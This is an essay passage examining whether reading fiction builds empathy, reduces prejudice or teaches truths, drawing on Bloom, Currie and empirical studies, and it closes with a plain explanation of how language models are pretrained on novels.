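Later research casts doubt on the result. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 studies and found that people did help identified victims more, but the correlation was only .05, which means identification accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in helping. The effect was reliable mainly under particular conditions, such as when the appeal showed a photograph of a single poor child. Maier and colleagues then reanalyzed these studies, found signs that disappointing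 results had gone unpublished, and put the corrected correlation at 0.002. They also tried to replicate the experiment with the little girl, and FORRT's entry on *Sympathy and callousness* lists that attempt as a failure and includes no others.

Bloom also says that people care more about one person than about eight when they focus on the one as an individual. In 2019 researchers tested this by asking 1,835 Americans how much of an imaginary $5 they would give toward treating one sick child or eight. The number of children made no clear difference, and neither did adding names and photographs. But participants offered less to children they knew to be Russian than to children they knew to be American, and reported less sympathy and compassion for them.

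So little evidence remains that people generally favor one identified victim over many, but there is better evidence that they favor their own group. *Empathy-motivated helping* (2006) reports an experiment in which empathy did more to increase people's intention to help when the person in need came from their own cultural group. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with groups that the researchers created in the laboratory.

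Bloom's claim about numbers also partly holds, since people should presumably give more to save eight children than to save one, and the Americans in the 2019 study didn't. But they were just as insensitive to numbers when they saw no names or faces, so empathy may not be the cause. They also felt less compassion for Russian children, which suggests that compassion, the emotion Bloom prefers to empathy, has a similar bias.

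### Whose story the novelist tells

Bloom likes novels and thinks empathy is central to the pleasure of fiction. He objects to empathy only as a moral guide. He told Allyson Kirkpatrick in a Guernica interview that it is "just amazing" to put yourself in the shoes of Anna Karenina or of a black teenager in the American South.

Bloom's argument applies to novels at least as well as to charity letters. A novelist can choose one life and spend 400 pages on it, far more than a letter that shows a donor one photograph. Bloom's example is his favorite book, Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita*. Its narrator, Humbert Humbert, sexually abuses a girl, and readers know her almost entirely through his descriptions. Bloom doubts that anyone could read twenty pages without feeling great empathy for Humbert. Once in Humbert's shoes, he says in the Garrison Institute article, "you can't help but adopt his goals".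 He gives no evidence that readers keep those goals after they close the book, and Humbert repels many of them long before then. Still, a skilled novelist can clearly win empathy for a character who doesn't deserve it.

According to Aqueduct Press' *But does fiction make us better* (2018), literary scholars discussing Bloom's doubts described both *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and *The Birth of a Nation*, D. W. Griffith's 1915 film glorifying the Ku Klux Klan, as powerful empathic works. Stowe's readers fear for Eliza, an enslaved mother who flees across an icy river because her owner has sold her small son. Griffith's audience fears for white people trapped in a cabin by Black soldiers, then feels relief when the Klan rescues them. The philosophers Kris Goffin and Stacie Friend note in *Learning Implicit Biases from Fiction* that the film uses close-ups to invite empathy with its white characters.

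The film drew on the novels of Thomas Dixon, whose writing taught white people to hate and fear Black Americans, according to Southern Cultures' *The great granddaddy of white nationalism*. Dixon and Griffith aroused this hatred partly by evoking pity for white victims. Bloom points out in his Carnegie Council lecture that Southern lynch mobs typically acted on stories about the rape of white women, whose suffering made people angry.

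Someone watching Griffith's film could feel just as much for its characters as a reader of Stowe's novel felt for Eliza, so the strength of the feeling is no guide to which work is closer to the truth. Slave owners really did sell children away from their mothers, whereas Griffith's heroic Klan was a lie. To judge between the two works, people need facts and some principle about how to treat others, as Bloom would expect. But the comparison doesn't show that reasoning would have been enough without empathy. Opponents of slavery had been publishing arguments for decades before Stowe's novel appeared in 1852, and if the novel deserves its reputation, it moved readers whom those arguments had not.

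Fiction can also lead people to do terrible things without appealing much to their empathy. *The Turner Diaries*, a racist novel that the American neo-Nazi William Luther Pierce published in 1978, has inspired more than 200 murders, including those in the Oklahoma City bombing. It influences readers partly by presenting violence as a rational choice. This counts against the view that stories only improve people. It is also a warning for Bloom, because bad reasoning can be as dangerous as misdirected feeling. He accepts this, and mentions the Nazi doctors who used their intelligence to talk themselves into atrocities.

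Bloom has another reason to expect little from novels that increase empathy. He says that many studies have looked for a link between low empathy and aggression and found none, and that a lack of self-control predicts violence much better. If so, a novel could make a violent man more empathic without making him less violent.

### Biases that readers do not notice

Goffin and Friend are concerned with implicit bias, an unconscious bias that affects how we see, judge or treat members of a group. People who sincerely reject racism may still have such biases. In one kind of experiment, participants play a computer game in which they must shoot anyone holding a gun. They shoot unarmed Black men significantly more often than unarmed white men.

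Fiction might reduce these biases through evaluative conditioning, in which people come to like or dislike something because it keeps appearing alongside something they already like or dislike. Noël Carroll, who defended Nussbaum's view of moral education, thinks *Uncle Tom's Cabin* worked this way. Stowe showed Black characters in loving families, and her readers, who already felt warmly about such families, came to feel some of that warmth toward the characters.

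Goffin and Friend accept that this can happen but point out that the process works equally well in reverse. Griffith cuts back and forth between heroic Klansmen and Black freedmen attacking people, so his audience learns to connect Black people with danger. A single book can also have both effects. The novelist James Baldwin complained that Stowe makes Tom good by making him humble towards white people. A white reader could finish the book liking Black people more and also expecting them to be submissive.

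They also argue that fiction is more likely to increase harmful biases than to reduce them. Most of the classics reflect the outlook of white middle-class men, and even well-meaning authors have biases they don't know about. In *Jane Eyre*, Charlotte Brontë connects Bertha Mason's dark hair and skin with savagery, and readers who know little of the critical debate about Bertha probably don't notice.

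Their best evidence comes from television. In 2009 Weisbuch, Pauker and Ambady studied eleven popular shows, including some that cast Black actors as doctors and scientists. They found that white actors often shifted slightly away from Black actors or squinted at them. People who watched such scenes picked up some of the bias, as measured by how much they said they liked the characters and how quickly they linked Black and white faces with good and bad words. Viewers can hardly resist this influence if they haven't noticed the actors' behavior, even if Carroll is right that audiences can resist a film like *Triumph of the Will* because it conflicts with what they already believe.

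This evidence shows that fiction can pass on bias, but not that it usually makes its audience more biased. That depends on how biased the audience already was. A viewer who knows Black people mainly from crime reports might become less biased after watching a Black surgeon save lives on television every week, even if the surgeon's white colleagues keep edging away from her. To show that fiction does more harm than good in this respect, Goffin and Friend would need to compare the bias in novels and television with the bias people meet elsewhere.

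They conclude only that if fiction can change biases for the better, it is more likely to change them for the worse. They add that prejudice is so common in ordinary life that fiction probably adds very little harm, and they don't want anyone to give up novels. But anyone who recommends a novel as a cure for prejudice should check what else is in it.

### Stories about people whom readers would ignore

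Defenders of fiction can use Bloom's spotlight metaphor to support their case. If people feel most for those who are nearby and similar, they need help to feel for those who are distant and different. A novel about a refugee can give her the attention that readers would otherwise give to their neighbors. Empathy's bias is then a reason to read such novels, as long as somebody chooses them well.

*Empathy and Attitudes* (Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues, 1997) reports some support for this idea from experiments using people whom participants believed to be real. Participants who felt empathy for a young woman with AIDS or a homeless man became more positive about that person's group as a whole. In a third experiment, about a convicted murderer, attitudes to murderers barely improved at first but had clearly improved one to two weeks later. Most studies of fiction test people immediately,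 so they could miss a delayed change like this.

Dan Johnson, who ran the experiment with the dropped pens, has also studied fiction about Muslims. His participants read either an excerpt from a novel told from a Muslim perspective or a synopsis of the same excerpt. Those who read the excerpt showed less racial stereotyping on a later test. This is a good comparison because both groups learned what happened, but only one got the storytelling. However, Johnson told the Garrison Institute that he had deliberately used a story with "moral characters and positive outcomes" for his study with the pens, and he thinks fiction can be abused like any other tool. His results therefore show the effects of a carefully chosen text, and a different text might have the opposite effect.

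*The Greatest Magic of Harry Potter* (Vezzali, Stathi and colleagues, 2015) reports the best-known study, an experiment with Italian primary school children. Some children read and discussed Harry Potter passages in which characters suffer prejudice, while others read and discussed unrelated passages from the same books. The passages about prejudice improved attitudes towards immigrants, but only among children who identified with Harry. This is encouraging because Harry is a wizard, not an immigrant, so the children had to apply what they read to people who do not appear in the books.

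However, the children talked about the passages with an adult, so the discussion may have caused some of the effect, as Keen would suspect. The article's other two studies were surveys of Italian teenagers and British university students. They found more tolerant attitudes among some of the young people who had read more of the books, but tolerant people may enjoy Harry Potter more.

Geoff Kaufman and Lisa Libby provide evidence for both sides in *Changing Beliefs and Behavior Through Experience-Taking* (2012). They studied how far readers lose themselves in a character and take on his thoughts and feelings. Readers did this more when a story revealed late, rather than early, that its hero was gay or Black. They also stereotyped him less and had more favorable attitudes towards gay or Black people afterwards. In another experiment, a story about a student who goes to vote had the greatest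 effect on readers' own voting when the student narrated it and attended their university.

The voting result is unusual because it concerns something readers did. It also supports Bloom's argument, since the story had the most effect when the hero belonged to the readers' own group. The delayed-revelation experiments show that a writer can get around this bias, but only by hiding what makes the character different until late in the story. A writer can't do this in a novel about life in a refugee camp, because readers need to know early on that the heroine is a refugee.

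Wimmer and colleagues combined many experiments and found no clear effect of fiction on judgments about other groups. Some stories can probably reduce prejudice for a while, but there is no good evidence that fiction in general does. Even a well-chosen novel corrects only part of the problem Bloom describes. It can direct readers' attention to a refugee instead of a neighbor, but readers won't learn from it how many refugees there are or which charity helps them best.

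### Can readers correct their own empathy?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu agree with Bloom that empathy is naturally biased towards people close to us and insensitive to large numbers. But in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* (2018), they argue that we can partly correct it. Empathizing with someone means imagining what they feel, and we can often choose whose feelings to imagine. A person who realizes that she has been thinking only about her own country's flood victims can then imagine what flood victims elsewhere feel. She uses reasoning to decide where to direct her empathy, and empathy then motivates her to help. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) defend a similar combination, describing reasoning and empathy in their title as "complementary features of altruism".

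Bloom concedes much of this. He writes in his book that "acts of will" can direct empathy, and he quotes Barack Obama on choosing to empathize with distant strangers as well as close friends. But he doubts that good intentions are enough. He told Kirkpatrick that orchestras used to hire mostly men, although the judges at auditions sincerely believed they were listening only to the music. Having the musicians play behind a screen helped. He thinks people need such procedures to protect them from their biases, because trying hard to be fair rarely works.

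In the charity experiment, people who reflected on their bias after a lesson about it gave less to the girl and no more to anyone else, which seems to support his doubts. But the lesson was one short paragraph, and the experiment's main effect has since failed to replicate, so it is weak evidence about what people can achieve with practice.

Bloom's orchestra example also suggests a defense of fiction that he does not consider. A reading list is a procedure too, and a school that decides in advance to assign novels about several groups does not have to rely on each student's willingness to empathize widely. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry would still prefer something closer to the orchestra's screen. According to Aqueduct Press, she thinks we can't give everyone else as much weight in our imagination as we give ourselves. She recommends setting aside our own characteristics instead, as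 the philosopher John Rawls did when he asked what rules people would choose if they did not know who they would be. Novels don't give readers much practice in that because they are full of detail about particular lives.

A review of Bloom's book in Current Affairs makes a more basic objection, that Bloom attacks something hardly anyone recommends. When the reviewer reads *Crime and Punishment*, he gets a better idea of what it might be like to be Raskolnikov, the student who kills a pawnbroker, but he does not feel as if he has murdered someone himself. He says that people who praise novels for increasing empathy usually mean this kind of understanding and do not want readers to weep whenever a character weeps. He adds that weighing harms and benefits requires such understanding. For example, an economist who favors free trade has to know what it is like to live in a town that has lost its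 industry before she can weigh the harm to the people there.

The reviewer's distinction is sound, but he underestimates how many people recommend shared feeling. Keen writes about readers who feel with characters, and Batson's hypothesis concerns an emotion, so Bloom's argument applies to many of fiction's defenders. It is weaker against Nussbaum's claim that novels help readers see a situation accurately. Bloom recommends listening to people whose lives differ from our own and then applying principles of justice. He has also written of books that "when it comes to understanding the lives of others, nothing else comes close".

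On that view, a novel could inform compassion without adding to the biases of empathy, except that the novelist would still choose whose life to explain. The novelist would also have to explain that life accurately. A reader who finishes *Crime and Punishment* with a clear sense of what it is like to be a murderer has learned something about murderers only if Dostoevsky's portrayal is accurate.

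## Currie's doubts about what fiction can teach

In *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), Gregory Currie questions cognitivism, the view that fiction can give knowledge or understanding of the real world. He thinks admirers of fiction have paid too little attention to the problem that readers often can't check fictional portrayals against reality. Most readers of *Crime and Punishment*, for example, have never met a murderer, so they can't compare Dostoevsky's portrait with a real murderer.

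Introducing the book in *Book Symposium*, an online discussion with other philosophers, Currie grants that fiction can give people reasonable beliefs, better skills and sometimes knowledge. But he thinks people who make more ambitious claims "owe us better arguments, and better evidence". He told Anna Ichino (2024), in *Conversation with Greg Currie*, that he had "never claimed categorically" that great literature cannot teach us about the mind and morality. He just sees many obstacles to showing that it does.

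In her review of *Imagining and Knowing*, Eileen John (2021) distinguishes Currie's criticism of cognitivists' arguments from his bolder doubt about "the extent to which fictions are ever reliable sources" of improvement in our thinking. The criticism could be right even if novels teach people a great deal, because cognitivists may have reached a true conclusion without good evidence. The bolder claim is about novels themselves and needs its own evidence. John praises the book but strongly disagrees with parts of it.

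### Evidence of harm and evidence of benefit

Currie accuses writers on fiction of a double standard. When someone says that a kind of fiction makes people ignorant or badly behaved, critics ask for evidence, and Currie thinks they are right to. Yet he finds that books in praise of fiction "fail to provide, or even consider providing, any evidence" (quoted in Kjeldgaard-Christiansen's 2020 review of *Imagining and Knowing*). He adds that we should be careful with the idea that fiction teaches us things, because "we want it to be true".

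Readers may apply a similar double standard to themselves. In a 2024 chapter, Currie and colleagues cite research in which people thought fiction could persuade others but were reluctant to admit that it could persuade them.

Psychologists have also looked mainly for benefits. Currie (2024) writes in *Art and civic values* that very few of the studies in the large meta-analysis he worked on with Wimmer and others were designed to measure harm. An empathy test can show that a story lowered readers' empathy, but not that it gave them false beliefs or left them with less concern for real people. He concludes that the research provides almost no evidence about whether fiction in general does harm.

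Different standards of evidence are sometimes fair. Banning a book takes something away from people, so a censor should need better evidence than a friend who recommends one. But this doesn't excuse people who want to make novels compulsory for law students, since the requirement would take up the students' time. On the other hand, Currie's complaint shows only that cognitivists have been careless, so his case against what they believe has to rest on other arguments.

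### Anne Boleyn's execution and her character

A woman may read in her horoscope that she will quarrel with her sister this week, believe it, and turn out to be right. Most philosophers would deny that she knew it, because the horoscope was right by luck. Many of them hold that knowledge has to come from a reliable process, meaning one that usually produces true beliefs.

Currie and colleagues apply this idea to Hilary Mantel's *Bring Up the Bodies*, a novel about Henry VIII's minister Thomas Cromwell. A reader may learn from it that the king's second wife, Anne Boleyn, was tried for treason and executed. This is a reasonable way to learn such a fact, because historical novelists normally keep to the major known events. But Mantel also portrays Boleyn as malign. The historical record is unclear about her character, and Mantel claimed the right to speculate about motives, so a reader who accepts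 the portrait could be right only by luck.

Mantel need not have been trying to inform anyone about the execution. If a colleague picks up an umbrella on her way out, we can infer that it is raining, although she hasn't told us so. Readers can learn from a novelist in the same way, as long as the novelist is reliable on the subject.

Currie offers a rule for deciding which parts of a realistic story to believe. In *Book Symposium*, Manuel García-Carpintero quotes Currie's rule that readers expect departures from the truth to be "justified by their narrative payoff". A novelist who sets a scene outside Milan's cathedral usually gains nothing by moving the building, so we can trust her about where it is. The rule sometimes fails, and García-Carpintero gives the example of Pedro Almodóvar's film *All About My Mother*, which could lead viewers to believe that a handsome flat is in a certain square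 in Barcelona when it is far from there.

By the same rule, readers should trust novelists least about motives, because novelists gain most from inventing them. A scheming Boleyn makes a better antagonist than one whose character nobody can make out. This weakens the case that fiction will improve conduct, since it means that novels are more reliable about dates and buildings than about people.

Currie and colleagues accept that a belief can improve without becoming perfectly accurate. A person who used to think the earth was flat and now thinks it is a sphere has improved her beliefs, although the earth isn't exactly a sphere. A novel could likewise replace a crude view of a marriage with a less crude one. But we need evidence from outside the novel of what marriages are like before we can call the change an improvement.

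### Do great novelists understand people better?

In his essay *Cracks in the glass*, Currie challenges an argument that admirers of Henry James might make, that he is reliable about motives because he was unusually perceptive. Currie imagines someone learning to ski. A slowed-down film of a champion shows what the champion did, but an animated cartoon shows only what the animator believes skiers do, or what would look good. A sensible learner would therefore ask how the animator knew. Currie thinks novelists are like the animator, since James is not recording anything when he spends a page on a thought that passes in seconds.

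Currie accepts that ordinary people have some understanding of one another. If we see a man walking away from a car with a petrol can, we know what he wants. Currie's doubts concern the subtle mental processes that people read Henry James to understand, such as Adam Verver's picturing his daughter as a sea creature in *The Golden Bowl*. He sees very little reason to think that novelists know more about these processes than anyone else does. He also gives little weight to critics' assurances. Samuel Johnson said that Shakespeare had shown how human nature would behave even in trials it could never face, and Currie replies that Johnson was in no position to know.

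In 2014, Theanna Bischoff and Joan Peskin tested how well fiction writers understand other people. According to OnFiction (2015), a blog about the psychology of fiction, they compared 20 people who had published a book of fiction, 20 less established writers and 20 people who did not write fiction. The participants took the eyes test, answered questions about 15 video clips of people interacting, and judged statements about what the characters in two short texts were thinking. The three groups did equally well. Independent experts also rated samples of the participants' fiction, and those rated higher did no better on the tests. Members of the public surveyed by the same researchers had expected writers to be better than average at understanding others.

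The result supports Currie, but the groups were very small. By the formula used earlier for studies of helping, two groups of 20 must differ by about 0.9 standard deviations, a large difference, for a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Bischoff and Peskin could easily have missed a moderate advantage. The tests also measure everyday perceptiveness, while admirers of James credit him with a rarer kind.

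OnFiction suggests that writers explore their own emotions, while readers meet many kinds of people in many circumstances. If so, someone who reads a hundred novels may learn more about others than someone who writes one. But any single novel would then be a doubtful guide to people unlike its author.

An earlier post, OnFiction (2011), rejects the comparison with an expert altogether. It argues that fiction is a simulation of social life, in which novelists offer a situation and invite readers to imagine themselves in it and notice how they feel, rather than describing how people behave. This is a good answer for the reader's own feelings, since she supplies those herself. But a simulation also has to be accurate, because a pilot who trains on a simulator with the wrong controls will be worse prepared to fly. In a novel, the author decides how everyone else responds to the hero, and those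 responses may be inaccurate.

### Who checks a novel?

Scientists don't have to rely on one another's insight, because they can repeat one another's experiments. Fiction has institutions too, such as publishers, prizes and university departments, but Currie argues that they are much less concerned with truth than scientific institutions are.

Peter Lamarque's review of *Imagining and Knowing* gives an example that supports Currie's doubts. A critic may find the theme that hope springs eternal in one novel and the theme that hopelessness prevails in another. She feels no need to choose between them or to ask psychologists which is true. Lamarque thinks this shows that critics value how well a writer develops a theme more than whether it is true. Unlike Lamarque, Currie thinks truth contributes to literary value, but he concedes that the literary world does little to take truth seriously.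 On either view, a prize or a good review is weak evidence that a novelist is right about people.

Brian Boyd, in *Learning from Fiction?*, replies that Currie misunderstands science and underrates the tests that fiction faces. Scientists aim at bold, imaginative discoveries, which often overturn ideas that had seemed secure and may later be overturned themselves. Storytellers have to satisfy expert critics and audiences with highly developed intuitions about people. They also correct one another. In Boyd's examples, James Joyce challenged Homer, and David Sloan Wilson's novel *Atlas Hugged* challenges Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*.

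Boyd is right that science depends on imagination, but scientists then test what they have imagined. Audiences do test fiction to some extent. A parent will notice if a six-year-old in a novel talks like an adult, but only because the parent already knows about six-year-olds. Readers could learn most where a novelist goes beyond what they know, but there their intuitions are a poor guide to whether she is right. Competition between storytellers has a similar limit. Someone who reads both Rand and Wilson learns that they disagree about selfishness, and may think harder about it, but she still has to find out elsewhere who is right.

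In a review of *Imagining and Knowing*, Rafe McGregor (2020) proposes a better check. James Jones's novel *The Thin Red Line* is about the fighting on the Pacific island of Guadalcanal in the Second World War. McGregor says we could find out whether it gives readers a good idea of combat by asking someone who had been in that battle or a similar one. This seems right, provided the veterans judge the details and not just whether the book moved them. If several independently said that Jones described the fear accurately, other readers would have a reason to trust him that doesn't depend on his style.

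Paloma Atencia-Linares, in *Book Symposium*, argues that the problem is the conventions of traditional fiction, not imagination. She points to Errol Morris's documentary *The Thin Blue Line*, about Randall Adams, who was serving a life sentence for murder. Morris staged the crime several times to show how the accounts of witnesses, suspects and police conflicted. Adams's side used the scenes in court to support his innocence. Viewers had to imagine events that might never have happened, yet the scenes helped them judge a real case. Currie replies that imagination can also mislead people. But the example suggests that invented scenes can teach when the maker ties them to a real record, as Mantel does with the execution but cannot do with Boleyn's motives.

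### Novels as thought experiments

In a thought experiment, a person imagines a case to test an idea. In an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot, someone must decide whether to sacrifice one life to save several from a runaway trolley. People can learn something from imagining this case, and some philosophers think that plays, films and novels can work in the same way.

Currie and colleagues agree that an invented story can be informative. We often imagine how a plan could go wrong so that we can change it before it does. The film *Fail Safe* (1964) shows an accidental American nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, which happens despite the controls meant to prevent it. If the film had represented the controls fairly, viewers would have had a reason to think nuclear war more likely than they had supposed. But people now generally agree that the film got the procedures wrong. A defender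 could say that it still conveys how terrible any failure would be. Currie and colleagues answer that *Dr. Strangelove*, an absurd comedy on the same subject, may do this better, because it doesn't lead viewers to rely on its technical details.

People who know the procedures can at least check *Fail Safe*, but Henrik Ibsen's play *An Enemy of the People* is harder to check. A doctor discovers that the water in his town's baths is contaminated, and the townspeople, who depend on visitors, turn against him. Ibsen seems to recommend individual conscience over majority opinion. Currie and colleagues say that he offers reasons as well as his own opinion, since his characters argue the question and the plot shows where short-sighted self-interest can lead. But Ibsen chose that outcome, and he could also make a view attractive by giving it to an attractive character, whose appeal is no evidence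 that the view is right.

Currie thinks long novels are even worse suited to the job. A good thought experiment is usually short and limited to one precise problem. A great novel has subplots and vivid characters, and it plays on the reader's emotions for days or weeks. Jonathan Gilmore (2022), in *Commentary on Fiction*, quotes Currie's explanation of why this matters. A reader's experience combines her responses to the events, the writing and the author, and she can't easily separate them. She may not know whether she sides with the heroine because the heroine is right or because her scenes are the best in the book.

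Nussbaum would say that real moral problems are also long and emotional, so a bare case about a trolley leaves out much of what makes them hard. Currie and colleagues also concede that ordinary attempts to change people's moral views are full of rhetoric too, and that a reader can put a novel down and think, which is harder to do while an authoritative person is talking. These points show that a novel may be no worse than a speech or a sermon, but not that it is reliable. A complicated case is better practice for life only if its complications resemble those of life, and readers of James cannot check whether they do.

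### False claims that readers believe

Experiments suggest that knowing the author made a story up does very little to make people skeptical of what they read in it.

Deborah Prentice and Richard Gerrig (1999) had people read a story containing false claims, such as that mental illness is contagious. They told some readers that the story was fiction and others that it was nonfiction. According to Currie and colleagues, those who thought it was fiction were *more* likely to accept the claims. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) found that a story's influence on people's opinions depended strongly on how absorbed they were in it, and very little on whether they took it for fiction or nonfiction. Two further studies, by Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio (2006) and by Markus Appel and Tobias Richter (2007), found that people pick up false beliefs from fiction quite easily. Appel and Richter also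 found that a story's persuasive effect grew over time. If that is typical, experimenters who question people straight after reading will underestimate this effect.

Of the first two studies, one found that the label lowers readers' guard and the other found that it makes no difference. The label did not protect readers in either study, but Currie and colleagues leave open whether it does in other circumstances.

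It is also unclear how many of these changes are changes of belief. Green and Brock questioned people right after they read the story, and absorbed readers were more willing to agree that the world is dangerous. Currie and colleagues point out that these readers may still have been upset. Saying that the world is dangerous can express a gloomy mood, which may pass by the next day. This explanation works less well for a factual claim like the one about mental illness.

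In *Cracks in the glass*, Currie starts his explanation of readers' credulity with an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (1993). Participants read a crime report and recommended a prison sentence. The report included statements that made the crime seem worse, printed in red and clearly marked as false. Participants who had to search for digits while reading still recommended longer sentences than people who had not seen the false statements.

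Currie borrows an idea from the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, that checking what we hear takes effort and that we mostly make the effort when something is at stake for us. Little usually depends on whether a novel is accurate, so readers check less. Currie suspects that a difficult literary style reduces checking further by distracting readers, as the digits distracted Gilbert's participants. If so, great novels would spread error better than bad ones. The evidence so far is against this. In Marsh and Fazio's research, the difficulty of a story's style made no significant difference to readers' credulity.

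Even if the label "fiction" made readers more suspicious of everything in a novel, their beliefs would not be more accurate. Suppose a novel contains 100 claims about the real world, of which 80 are true. A trusting reader who believes half of the true claims and half of the false ones comes away with 40 true beliefs and 10 false ones. A wary reader who believes a tenth of each comes away with 8 true beliefs and 2 false ones. For both readers, 80 percent of these beliefs are true, the same proportion as in the novel. To do better, a reader has to know which claims to doubt, and she can't learn that from the word "fiction" on the cover.

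### Feeling that one has learned something

Many people are certain that they have learned from Tolstoy, but Currie, quoted by Elisabeth Schellekens in *Book Symposium*, says it seems "poor form" to ask them exactly what they learned. Currie and colleagues don't think such testimony is worthless, but they compare it to pupils' assurances that they have learned French very well, which a school would check with an exam.

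If readers haven't learned anything, Currie needs to explain why so many think they have. He suggests that they are pretending. Readers of *Anna Karenina* already pretend to be learning about a real woman called Anna, and Currie thinks this pretense may spread, without their noticing, to what they seem to be learning about love. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen calls this the book's weakest argument. Readers sincerely believe that they have learned something, and Currie identifies no fact about them that would show they are pretending.

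Gilmore points out that if the good people get from novels is often a pretense, the harm may be one too. A reader who seems to have absorbed a cruel outlook may only be imagining that she has. Currie can't easily accept this, because he also relies on experiments in which people seem to pick up false beliefs from fiction. The experiments are the better evidence, since someone who says, after closing the book, that mental illness is contagious is probably not pretending.

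Schellekens has a different explanation of why readers can't say what they learned. She thinks we learn from years of reading rather than from single books, so asking what *Anna Karenina* taught someone is like asking what she learned in 1998. A reader may come to understand loneliness by connecting novels by V. S. Naipaul, J. M. Coetzee and Joseph Conrad with one another and with her own life. She gains "the scaffolding necessary for seeing the world differently", but she may be unable to say which part came from which book.

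In his reply, Currie finds it very plausible that any learning from fiction is gradual, but he suggests that reading may instead be like eating. A meal restores our energy, and we notice if we miss one, but regular meals don't make us more energetic every year. He also argues that research could detect slow effects. Nobody can measure the harm done by one cigarette, yet researchers have linked even one to four cigarettes a day to health risks, and they can separate the effects of smoking from those of age. Similar research on novels is possible in principle, though Currie doubts that anyone will pay for it.

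McGregor complains that Currie demands evidence without saying what would count as good evidence. Researchers who test people straight after reading may be looking for an effect too small to matter, but if they wait for a larger one, other influences have time to interfere. McGregor is right that Currie should have said more, but the difficulty is smaller than McGregor thinks. Researchers can assign the reading at random and use a larger study to make up for the extra noise.

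### Does Currie's theory of imagination settle the question?

Lamarque, who sympathizes with Currie's skepticism, thinks the first part of the book biases the argument against learning from fiction. Currie argues there that our responses to fiction are imaginative counterparts of ordinary states of mind. Someone watching *Othello* imagines, in a belief-like way, that Desdemona is in danger, without believing it. Likewise, the audience feels "quasi-pity", which is appropriate if the play represents Desdemona as pitiable, whether or not she exists. Some people have thought that tragedy educates our emotions by letting us feel pity in safety. If Currie is right, Lamarque says, we feel only quasi-pity, "and who needs to be trained in quasi-pity?" Currie presents his doubts as a matter of evidence, but his theory seems to rule out learning before he considers any evidence.

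Gilmore answers Lamarque's question by comparing quasi-pity to a training run. Training runs make people better at races because the two are alike in the ways that matter to the body, and quasi-pity could likewise be good practice for pity if they are alike in the right ways. There are grounds for doubt, since we often laugh at things in a comedy that would pain us in life. But Gilmore thinks Currie criticizes these emotions in two inconsistent ways. If our feelings about fiction are meant to entertain us, their inaccuracy isn't a failure. If they are meant to represent things accurately, as ordinary emotions are, then they aren't so different from ordinary emotions.

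In *Art and civic values*, Currie describes imagination as an evolved capacity for planning, which uses the same powers of inference and mind reading that we use in real life. He now says there is "no incoherence" in the idea that imagined events can guide thought and action, so his theory leaves research to settle whether they do. His other arguments never depended on quasi-pity. For example, a playgoer who feels real pity for Desdemona can still ask how Shakespeare knew what jealousy does to a marriage.

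### Understanding and skill

Many cognitivists say that Currie is looking for the wrong thing. They think fiction gives readers understanding, skills, or a sense of what an experience is like, rather than a list of facts.

A novel about prison may make a reader feel she knows what it is like to be there, but Currie argues that nobody has evidence about how closely such imagined experiences resemble real ones. If she later goes to prison, she may feel that the novel was accurate, but Currie and colleagues point out that she would be comparing prison with her memory of what she imagined, and that memory may have changed.

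Skill in understanding other people is easier to test, and the experiments on theory of mind suggest at most a small benefit. Currie adds that novels may be bad practice. A narrator can tell us what a character is thinking, which gives us what he calls "an easily won certainty" that we never have about our friends. A devoted reader might therefore become overconfident. Researchers could test this by asking people how sure they are of each answer on the eyes test. If reading fiction raised their confidence more than their scores, that would support Currie's concern.

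Noël Carroll thinks fiction helps us apply the moral principles we already have to complicated cases and see connections between them, but rarely gives us new ones. Currie replies in *Cracks in the glass* that someone who sees a new connection between two of her beliefs has acquired a third belief, and we can ask whether it is true. This is a good reply about connections, but it doesn't cover cases in which a story reminds a reader of something she already believed.

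Currie and colleagues suggest that the message of the film *The Third Man* is that we should not support our friends when they do evil things. Stated that way, it is a platitude, but a person whose friend is doing something evil may be tempted to ignore it, and a vivid reminder could help her. They say such fictions can be valuable because they "help to connect belief more effectively to action". This is the closest Currie comes to saying how fiction might improve conduct, and it doesn't require the reader to learn anything new.

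### From knowing more to acting better

Even if all of Currie's arguments failed and novels taught people a great deal, it would not follow that readers behave better. Knowledge improves conduct when ignorance was the obstacle, as it was for readers of *The Jungle*. But people often know what they should do and don't do it, as the surveys of ethics professors suggested.

A reader can come to act better without learning anything true. Currie allows that a false belief taken from fiction could have good effects, such as making people more confident or holding a community together. A reader who comes away from Mantel with a mistaken idea of Anne Boleyn might still become slower to believe gossip about a colleague. Currie's arguments about reliability therefore don't rule out that novels improve conduct, but they make it hard to predict which novels will, because a false picture of other people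 could just as easily make the reader more suspicious of her colleague.

The same uncertainty affects reminders. Someone who has seen *An Enemy of the People* may find it easier to stand up at a public meeting and tell her neighbors that their water is unsafe. If she is right, the play has helped the town. But a woman who is wrong can identify with Ibsen's doctor just as strongly, and she may take her neighbors' anger as a sign that she is right. She would have to get the water tested to find out.

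## What language models learn from fiction, and whether Currie's doubts apply

Currie wrote about human readers, but developers also train language models on novels. A model has never met anyone it could compare with Henry James's characters, which might seem to make Currie's doubts more serious. But developers can train it on far more books than any person could read, and researchers can test it in ways they could not test a human reader.

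### How a novel changes a model

Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, trace the use of novels to train language models back to 2018. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on BookCorpus, a collection of about seven thousand novels, including a good deal of romance and fantasy. Google then trained its BERT model on the same collection and Wikipedia. Roland and So also cite the journalist Alex Reisner, who found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training data for Meta's LLaMA model were fiction.

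In pretraining, the model assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in a text. Suppose a novel contains the words "He clenched his jaw". After "He clenched his", the model might give "fist" a probability of 50 percent and "jaw" 20 percent. The training program then scores the prediction, usually with a loss of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word the novelist used. Here the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, and it would have been about 0.7 if the novelist had written "fist".

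The program next works out how to change each of the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss, and it moves each weight very slightly in that direction. The model might now give "jaw" a probability of 20.1 percent. Over billions of words, these small changes add up to everything the model learns from its training texts.

The procedure is the same for a novel, a bus timetable and a chemistry textbook. It doesn't require the model to feel anything for the man with the clenched jaw, take an interest in him, or decide whether the story is true. No step checks whether the novelist was right about how angry men behave.

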